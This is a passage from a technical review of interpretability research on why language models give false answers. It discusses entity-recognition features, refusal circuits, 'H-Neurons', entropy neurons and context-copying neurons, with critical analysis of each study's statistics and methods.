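Here p_m and p_a are the logit-lens probabilities for chosen feed-forward and attention outputs. The first sum trains the feed-forward layers to promote the true answer, and the second trains attention to favour that answer over the model's earlier wrong answer.

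They trained each model on questions it had answered incorrectly, then tested it on paraphrases of those questions. They also checked how many of its originally correct answers it kept. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Each cell gives the percentage of paraphrases answered correctly, followed by the percentage of originally correct answers kept.

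| Model and training | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ordinary | 41.8 / 82.3 | 44.1 / 96.5 |
| Llama-2, with the extra terms | 47.6 / 95.5 | 48.2 / 95.6 |
| Pythia, ordinary | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.7 / 96.7 |
| Pythia, with the extra terms | 46.9 / 92.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 |
| GPT-J, ordinary | 34.4 / 86.0 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| GPT-J, with the extra terms | 43.8 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

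The extra terms improved results on the paraphrases by 4 to 11 percentage points. However, the models had already seen the answers to these questions in training, so the test measures how well they give those answers when the questions are reworded. It doesn't show that their recall improved for any other fact.

It also provides little evidence that enrichment errors and extraction errors are distinct, because the paper only reports training the feed-forward and attention outputs together. If they are distinct, training only the feed-forward outputs should mainly repair enrichment errors, and training only the attention outputs should mainly repair extraction errors.

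### Recognising a name

Neither type of error explains why the model answers instead of declining. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that models represent whether a name is familiar, and that this affects whether they answer.

They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

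x ≈ b + Σ a(j) · d(j)

Here b is a constant vector, d(j) is a feature, and a(j) is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. A feature is a direction in the residual stream, so it need not correspond to a single neuron.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the entities in between. For each feature, they computed

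separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and reversed the order of the two shares to find features for unknown entities. They then chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

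The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features also affected the chat version. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction to the smaller chat model's residual stream, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the weights so that no component could write along this direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

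These additions were about twice as long as the residual stream, so they may have pushed the model well outside its normal range. Ten random features added at the same strength served as a comparison. The change to the weights is better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity direction, because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

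The effect comes partly from changes in attention. In the smaller Gemma model, heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to names, even known ones. This complicates how Yu, Cao and colleagues classify errors. If the model fails to recognise a name whose attributes it has stored, the heads may attend to it too little and miss the answer. Using the logit lens, they would classify this as an extraction error, although the failure began with recognition.

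### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, declines to answer by default and that recognizing a name turns this refusal off. The default arises because features associated with the assistant's role directly promote features for being unable to answer, and features for names in general promote features for unfamiliar names. A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates known-entity features, which suppress the refusal and allow the model to answer.

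A false answer can then arise when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. The paper's example is Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. Combined with the findings on attention, the sequence would be:

1. The name activates the known-entity features.
2. These features suppress the default refusal.
3. Attention heads look for the requested attribute at the name, but earlier layers haven't added it.
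4. The model gives the most likely word of the right kind, such as a plausible title or place.

The evidence for the first two steps comes from Claude and the evidence for the role of attention in the third comes from Gemma, so no single experiment has shown the whole sequence. The method used on Claude doesn't trace why a head attends to one token rather than another, so it could not have detected the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found.

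Their Gemma results only partly fit the idea that the model refuses by default and that recognizing an entity suppresses the refusal. Removing the unknown-entity direction greatly reduced refusals, as expected if that direction helps produce them. But strengthening the known-entity feature should also have reduced refusals a lot, and it hardly did. The feature they chose may not be the one that suppresses refusals, or Gemma may rely less on such suppression than Claude does.

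Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, report almost the opposite order in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model's first word, they computed

margin = highest logit of a word that begins an answer − highest logit of a word that begins an abstention

A positive margin means the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the margin was positive 27% of the time on average. Contributions in favour of answering built up until about 80% of the way through the network, whether the model answered or abstained. When the model abstained, the margin turned sharply negative only after that point.

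This suggests that these models lean towards answering, and that the correction comes late and is often too weak. But it doesn't rule out a default refusal, because the margin adds up only direct effects on the output. Refusal features in the middle layers could act through later layers, and would then appear in the margin only when those later layers contributed to the words that begin an abstention. Two of the three question sets also came with documents, so only part of the evidence concerns answers from memory.

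Nguyen and colleagues identified the components involved by training a gate on every attention head and feed-forward layer. A median of 5.2% of components mattered, and on average a quarter of these were feed-forward layers. That is a high share, since a model can have 32 attention heads for every feed-forward layer.

However, removing the components labelled as promoting answers turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions, the opposite of what the label suggests. The gates select components that contribute more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so some of these components may also push the model to abstain when a question is unanswerable. Amplifying the selected components by up to three times raised the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 41.8%, as expected.

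### Detecting an invented name and refusing to answer

A model can make up an answer about an invented entity even when its activations distinguish invented entities from real ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

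To find out which components carry this distinction, the researchers defined a direction by averaging the model's output-matrix vectors for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracting the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". They then measured how much further each component moved the residual stream along this direction for invented entities than for real ones. Feed-forward layers contributed 42.3 units to the difference and attention 7.5. Most of the feed-forward contribution came from layers 18 to 25.

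The ratio applies only to one direction, which measures whether the model is about to begin its answer cautiously, so it doesn't show that feed-forward layers do most of the recognising. A second direction, built from the average difference between the two groups' internal values, separated the groups just as well but was almost at right angles to the first. A single attention head in layer 9 also separated them perfectly. The recognition may therefore happen much earlier, partly through attention, and the late feed-forward layers may only convert it into a preference for cautious words.

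The figures for single layers are also inconsistent. The paper gives the contribution of each late feed-forward layer as 5 to 7 units in one place, but the difference at any single feed-forward layer as about 0.01 in another. The second figure may use a different scale, since Gemma normalises a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

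Steering the model was much harder than detecting the invented names:

- Adding the direction built from the groups' average difference made the model refuse less often.
- Adding the direction built from cautious words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.
- Amplifying a layer-22 feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals.

The last result seems to contradict the near-total refusal that Ferrando and colleagues produced in the same chat model. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Their features were in the middle layers, where a change can still affect the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract attributes, while a change at layer 22 comes too late to affect those heads.

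But those heads may not be essential for familiar facts. When Galeone and colleagues removed all attention outputs from layer 17 onwards, the model still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly, and it refused 75% of the questions about invented ones, up from 60%. The 60% baseline matches a set of 20 invented entities used elsewhere in the paper, so the increase may be only three questions.

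The best repair combined the cautious direction with one built from words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot". If d is the cautious direction and r is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it, the researchers added

cos(15°) · d + sin(15°) · r

multiplied by 15. On a separate test, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model lost only one of 55 real questions to a mistaken refusal.

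It's unclear how much the 15° rotation contributed, because the separate test compared the rotated direction with no intervention but not with the unrotated direction. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

### Changing an answer after it has begun

The same model can also answer a question correctly one time and falsely another, because it chooses each word partly at random. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 continuations from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were false. When asked for Myanmar's capital, the model sometimes correctly gave Naypyidaw and sometimes gave Yangon, the country's largest city.

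In these cases the error evidently doesn't come from missing knowledge. To test whether an internal value could correct a false answer, Akarlar replaced the residual stream at one layer, just after the first new word, with its value from a correct continuation of the same prompt. Doing this at the best layer corrected 8 of 24 cases (33.3%). Values from correct continuations of other prompts corrected 6 of 48 (12.5%), and sampling again gave a correct answer in 5 of 48 (10.4%).

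The evidence for a specific effect is weak. The comparison with other prompts has a p-value of 0.056, and the 33.3% rate is the highest from 28 layers, with no correction for picking it afterwards. The average over all layers was 16.0%. The 33.3% result is listed as layer 24 in the abstract and the layer-by-layer results, but as layer 20 in the table of controls. The paper also reports 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% for single patches at layer 20, which shows how much a rate based on 24 trials can vary.

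Patching in the other direction, from a false continuation into a correct one, made the answer false in up to 87.5% of cases. Akarlar concludes that false answers are more stable than true ones. But the model answered these prompts correctly only about one time in ten when sampled again without a patch, so almost any disruption might lead to a false answer. The controls cover only attempts to correct errors. Patching values from unrelated prompts into correct continuations would show whether values from false continuations have an effect that unrelated values don't.

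Patching the internal values also leaves the first word in the text. If the model has already written "Yangon", later positions can attend to that word, which works against a single patch. This could explain why patching several steps in a row corrected more answers than patching one. Because each patch replaced the whole residual stream, the experiment can't show whether attention heads or feed-forward layers were responsible.

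### Missing facts, wrong selection and false recognition

If feed-forward layers store facts, they should add little about a subject the model never learned about. Enrichment errors fit this prediction. But the logit lens can miss information that later layers use, and we should suspect that it did in GPT-J because the share of enrichment errors there is high.

A missing fact also doesn't explain where the false answer comes from. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) offers a possible source. The study asked four models about invented subjects, using 15 relations, and counted every definite answer as a hallucination. It also measured how well a single linear map converts a subject's vector into the answer's vector for each relation. Models made up answers more often for relations where the map fitted better, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. Such a map produces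 an output for any name, so the model can answer without having stored anything about the subject. The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 relations, but they are evidence against treating every confident answer as the retrieval of a stored fact.

If the classification is right, extraction errors support the storage account more directly. The model would have the correct fact in its feed-forward layers and lose it afterwards, so storing and selecting would be separate steps. The Myanmar example shows that a model can have the right answer available and still give a wrong one, but not that feed-forward layers held the answer or that attention heads made the wrong choice. To show that, we would need two wordings that begin with the same name, one answered correctly and one not, and to patch the attention outputs at the final position from the correctly answered wording into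 the other.

False recognition is harder to assign to either storage or selection. A model doesn't need any particular fact about a name's bearer to register the name as familiar. Yet the late feed-forward layers in Gemma respond differently to invented and real names, and some feed-forward layers help determine whether a model answers. Strong feed-forward activity before a false answer could therefore reflect familiarity, or a move towards caution, without any recall of a fact.

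To separate familiarity from knowledge, we could train a small model on text that often mentions some invented people but never gives their birthplaces, then teach it to decline questions about people it hasn't seen. If it makes up birthplaces for the familiar names but declines for new ones, recognizing a name is enough to produce false answers. We could then remove the feed-forward outputs at the familiar names to test whether these layers contribute to the errors, even though they can't contain the birthplaces.

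## Single feed-forward neurons that predict hallucination

The work on false answers described so far mostly concerns whole layers, attention heads or directions in the residual stream. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for single feed-forward neurons whose activity differs between false and correct answers. They report that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons, which they call H-Neurons, are enough to predict a false answer. "Hallucination" here means a false answer to a question asked without a document.

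An H-Neuron is supposed to signal errors about any subject, whereas a knowledge neuron, as Dai and colleagues use the term, is supposed to hold one fact. H-Neurons could therefore exist whether or not feed-forward layers store facts.

### How the method selects neurons

The researchers asked each model general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, sampling ten random responses to each question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, never declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

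For each token, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. Since neuron j adds its activation z(j) times its value vector v(j), its contribution is

c(j) = |z(j)·v(j)| / |Σ z(i)·v(i)|

where the bars stand for the length of a vector and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. The contributions don't add up to 1, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Two neurons that each add a vector of length 3, at right angles to each other, produce an output of length 4.24, so each has a contribution of 0.71. The measure also ignores the sign of the activation.

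The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens. They then trained a classifier to give a 1 to the answer tokens of false responses and a 0 to everything else. (The paper's printed formula swaps true and false responses, but its text is clear.) The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight θ(j) for each neuron's contribution. Training minimises

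− Σ [y log σ(θ·x) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(θ·x))] + λ Σ |θ(j)|

where y is the label and σ(θ·x) is the predicted probability. The last term is the L1 penalty, and it makes most of the weights exactly zero. A simpler problem with one weight shows why. Suppose the data alone would set the weight to a, and we minimise ½(θ − a)² + λ|θ|. The best θ is a − λ if a is greater than λ, and zero if a lies between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.5, a neuron whose weight would have been 0.8 keeps a weight of 0.3, while a neuron at 0.3 drops out. An L2 penalty, ½λθ², gives a/(1 + λ) instead, so the weights shrink to about 0.53 and 0.2 and neither neuron drops out.

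The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights. Llama-3.1-8B has roughly nine out of 458,752 (about 0.002%), and Mistral-7B has about 160. These counts are small partly because of the choice of λ, since a weaker penalty would have kept more neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of detection accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed with little loss of recall, so the model's intact recall is not an independent finding about them.

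### Detection against random neurons

For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of responses classified correctly, first with H-Neurons and then with random ones. The test sets were balanced, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
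| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The H-Neurons did better in every case except Llama-3.1-8B on invented entities, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap", where they did worse than guessing. The other models' high scores on this test are also hard to interpret. A faithful response to a question about something that doesn't exist is presumably a refusal, so a classifier could succeed just by distinguishing answers from refusals.

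On real questions, the classifier may be responding to something that accompanies false answers, such as the obscurity of the question. The correct and false answers in its training data came from different questions, and a model is more likely to fail on obscure ones, so a neuron that is active for rare names would look like an H-Neuron. Questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, like those Akarlar used, would control for this, but the selection procedure excluded them.

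Another problem is that activity was measured at the answer's own tokens. If the answer is a single token, the model has already chosen it by the time it processes that position, so the activity there can't have caused the choice. In a longer answer, that activity could have influenced only the later tokens.

### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test for causal effects, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. As the factor increased, the models generally became more likely to

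- accept a false premise in a question, such as one about a cat's feathers
- adopt a false claim from a text in the prompt
- abandon a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

Amplifying the H-Neurons also generally made the models more likely to follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that these neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety.

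The effects were moderate and not always steady. Compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 for each one-unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points, tripling the activations would add about 6 points in a small model. The paper shows no matching curves for random neurons, so some of the change may come from any disturbance of this size.

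Weaker recall would explain much of the pattern as well as over-compliance does. A model that has partly lost access to its knowledge of cats or Marie Curie is less likely to reject a false premise or a false text, or to stand by its answer. Measuring accuracy on ordinary questions at each factor would help separate the two explanations. None of the four tests counts false answers to ordinary questions, although the researchers selected the neurons for predicting such answers. They acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

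The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, before any instruction tuning, and instruction tuning hardly changed the neurons' weights. So what they respond to doesn't depend on a model having learned to please users.

### False answers and ungrounded answers

The test with false texts shows why calling a neuron a "hallucination neuron" is different from calling it a "neuron behind ungrounded answers". The test uses FaithEval, in which the model has to answer from a made-up passage that contradicts the model's stored knowledge. FaithEval counts the passage's answer as correct, but Gao and colleagues call the same score compliance with a misleading context.

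In Fakepedia's terms, such an answer is grounded but not factual, so amplifying the H-Neurons produced more grounded answers. If these neurons caused models to ignore a text, amplifying them should have produced fewer. The neurons predict false answers when there is no document, but amplifying them can make a model follow a document more closely.

Suppressing these neurons in a retrieval system might make the model more resistant to a false document, but it might also make the model less likely to use a correct one that contradicts its outdated memory. The experiment used only false passages, so it doesn't show how large the second effect would be.

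### The five diagnostics

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and found that the selected neurons again predicted hallucination. In Gemma, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA and eight gave 0.974 on biomedical questions, but four gave only 0.628 on Natural Questions.

Their claim to have improved on the original results on the first two collections rests on an unfair comparison. They compare how far their AUROC exceeds chance with how far the original accuracy exceeds that of random neurons, a stricter baseline.

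They then checked, with five diagnostics, whether the selected neurons are the only ones that carry the signal:

1. Correlation. They looked for neurons outside the selected set whose activity closely followed that of a selected neuron. Of 22 selected neurons across the three collections, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one outsider.
2. Stability. They repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data and measured the overlap between the resulting sets, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in both. The average was 0.45 to 0.69. Two sets of ten that share six neurons have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.
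3. Choice of penalty. They trained the classifier again with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top neurons. Between 0% and 25% of the original selection was among them.
4. Intervention. They suppressed and amplified the neurons, and compared the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
5. Overlap between datasets and models. The sets for TriviaQA and biomedical questions shared four neurons, but no neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets.

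We would expect the first three results from an L1 penalty when neurons are correlated. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same contribution x. The classifier computes θ(A)·x + θ(B)·x, so only the sum of the two weights affects its predictions. If the best sum is 2, weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty of 2λ, so the data don't determine which pair the classifier learns.

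Now suppose A's contribution is very slightly larger than B's in this sample, so a smaller weight on A has the same effect. The solution with the lowest L1 penalty then puts all the weight on A and exactly zero on B. In another sample, B's contribution may be larger, and A gets zero instead. An L2 penalty depends on the squares of the weights, which add up to 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so it keeps both neurons. A weight of zero under the L1 penalty is therefore not evidence that a neuron carries no signal.

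The way contribution is measured may partly explain the correlations. The formula uses the same denominator for every neuron in a layer. If the layer's total output is small for some responses, every neuron's contribution rises for those responses, and neurons with unrelated activations will appear correlated. Cavus and colleagues also don't report how often a random neuron correlates above 0.7 with another of the model's 348,160 neurons, so we can't tell whether 19 out of 22 is unusual.

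The selection isn't arbitrary, however, because sets this small would almost never share four neurons by chance. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and biomedical questions, and in MedGemma's biomedical set. The classifier trained on TriviaQA also reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Natural Questions. So the method seems to find a real signal that many neurons share and pick a few of them to represent it.

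### What suppression did to accuracy

The effects of the interventions were small. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and questions | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 |

Cavus and colleagues consider this a confirmation of the causal claim, because the difference between suppressing the neurons and leaving them unchanged was statistically significant in both models. But suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy. If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised it.

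The scoring could reconcile this with over-compliance. It counted any refusal as incorrect, so a model that became more cautious would lose accuracy without making more false statements. The same rule affects the training data, since the "hallucinated" group could include questions that the model declined to answer. Counting refusals separately would show whether suppression made the models more cautious or just worse at answering.

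The comparison with random neurons also gives the causal claim little support. The paper lists 48.2% for Gemma and 50.4% for MedGemma, apparently the accuracy after suppressing random neurons. If so, suppressing random neurons caused more than half as large a drop in Gemma as suppressing the H-Neurons did. In MedGemma, it changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the H-Neurons did.

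### Other fields and other datasets

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-Neuron classifiers for five models in six fields. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in a different field. This drop doesn't necessarily contradict the successful transfers in Gemma, because the tasks were much more varied and included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code. A wrong answer on such a task isn't a failure to recall a fact, so we shouldn't expect the same neurons to predict it.

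When they repeated the selection with different random seeds, the average overlap between the sets of neurons was 0.467. They take this as a sign that the signal is real, while Cavus and colleagues treat a similar figure as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, because the overlap is far above chance but too low to single out any particular neuron as essential.

### Larger sets of random neurons

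Gao and colleagues compared their neurons with random sets of the same small size. Random neurons do much better in larger sets, as Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found. They measured activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, which avoids the timing problem of H-Neurons. They scored each neuron by

score(j) = |average of δ(j) for false answers − average of δ(j) for true answers| · |v(j)|

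where δ(j) is the neuron's activation minus one of the inputs from which the layer computes it. They chose this difference after comparing three versions.

The table gives the AUROC of linear classifiers on CounterFact questions. Each set has one neuron per entry in the residual stream, or 4,096 neurons in Mistral and Llama.

| Neurons | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
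| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models. This can happen if many neurons each carry a weak signal. Suppose each neuron's average differs between true and false answers by a tenth of a standard deviation, and its values follow a bell curve. One such neuron has an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing. If the neurons vary independently, the sum of 100 of them differs by a full standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Real neurons are correlated, so the gain from adding more is smaller and levels off.

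On TriviaQA, selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons beat random sets from the same layers in every model, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, the selected neurons never beat the random average in Qwen. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that selection gives a compact way to read the signal but doesn't identify all the neurons that carry it. They didn't intervene on the neurons.

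*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions. In BioMistral-7B, 500 random neurons from one layer reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier. However, the study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. For Meditron-7B, another model in the study, the share of wrong answers ranged from 5% to 74% across the datasets. Based on the paper's counts, a classifier given only the source dataset of each question would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, compared with the reported 0.796. Random neurons may therefore have done well largely because their activations reflect the type of question.

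The interventions by Vankadaru and colleagues are more relevant to whether these neurons cause hallucination. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the difference could be due to chance. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, targeted steering never differed significantly from the controls. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers, and all the steering was at single layers. But targeted steering showed no advantage in the larger datasets either, and stronger steering didn't help.

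### Neurons chosen for using the context

Another approach is to select neurons by how they respond to a text, instead of by whether the answer is false. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, adapted the integral that Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons. Let a be a neuron's activation when the model sees only the question, and b its activation when the context comes first. The score is

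score = (b − a) · ∫ P′(a + α(b − a)) dα, for α from 0 to 1

where P is the probability of the context's answer, given the full prompt, as a function of this neuron's activation. As with knowledge neurons, the exact integral is just a difference, here P(b) − P(a), or the probability the answer would lose if this one neuron behaved as though there were no context.

They kept the neurons that scored highly on the most examples and multiplied their weights by a factor of 2 to 20. Strengthening up to 16 neurons was enough to produce large effects on MemoTrap, a test in which the model must give a well-known proverb an unusual ending. For example, it must end "Long absent, soon" with "returned" instead of the familiar "forgotten". LLaMA-2-7B gave the requested ending in 24.5% of cases before the change and 56.1% after it, while its rate of giving the familiar ending fell from 51.0% to 18.6%. Strengthening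 random neurons made little difference.

The gains were uneven. Gemma-2B improved only from 23.2% to 24.7%. On multiple-choice questions with texts that argue for a wrong option, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat improved from 55.0% to 76.1% on one collection, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved only from 57.4% to 57.9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the change rarely harms general ability, yet Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 50.7% to 36.9%.

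MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction about a word, not whether it accepts a fact from a document. The multiple-choice results suggest that the neurons can also help with longer texts, at least in some models. Most of the candidate neurons were in the top layers. The results agree with Huang and colleagues' evidence that some feed-forward layers help a model use a document.

Strengthening either these neurons or H-Neurons makes models follow the prompt more, although the first group was selected for supporting the context's answer and H-Neurons for predicting false answers. Running both methods on the same model would show whether they select some of the same neurons.

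### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer have almost no direct effect on which word the model prefers, but affect how confident it is. These are entropy neurons. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, selected them partly by

ρ(j) = |V₀ᵀ v(j)| / |v(j)|

where V₀ contains the directions in the residual stream that the model's output matrix nearly ignores. A neuron with ρ = 1 writes only along these directions. It can still make the residual stream longer, and normalisation then shrinks everything else in the stream, which brings the words' scores closer together.

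The researchers tested whether these neurons suppress copying from the context, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activations of roughly 6 to 14 entropy neurons per model with their averages, and did the same for 100 random sets of other neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the context's answer, first for entropy neurons and then for random ones. The columns separate answers that originally matched neither the context nor the model's memory from those that originally came from memory.

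| Model | From neither source | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 2.2 / 0.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | 3.3 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The first column supports this in four of the five models. The second column is the better test of a conflict between text and memory. Entropy neurons had a larger effect than random neurons in that column only for Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B. In each model, at most 1% of all answers changed source.

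We would expect such small effects from the definition. The researchers always chose the most probable word, and a neuron that only brought the scores closer together would not change their order. The few answers that did change probably did so because these neurons still have a slight direct influence on individual words.
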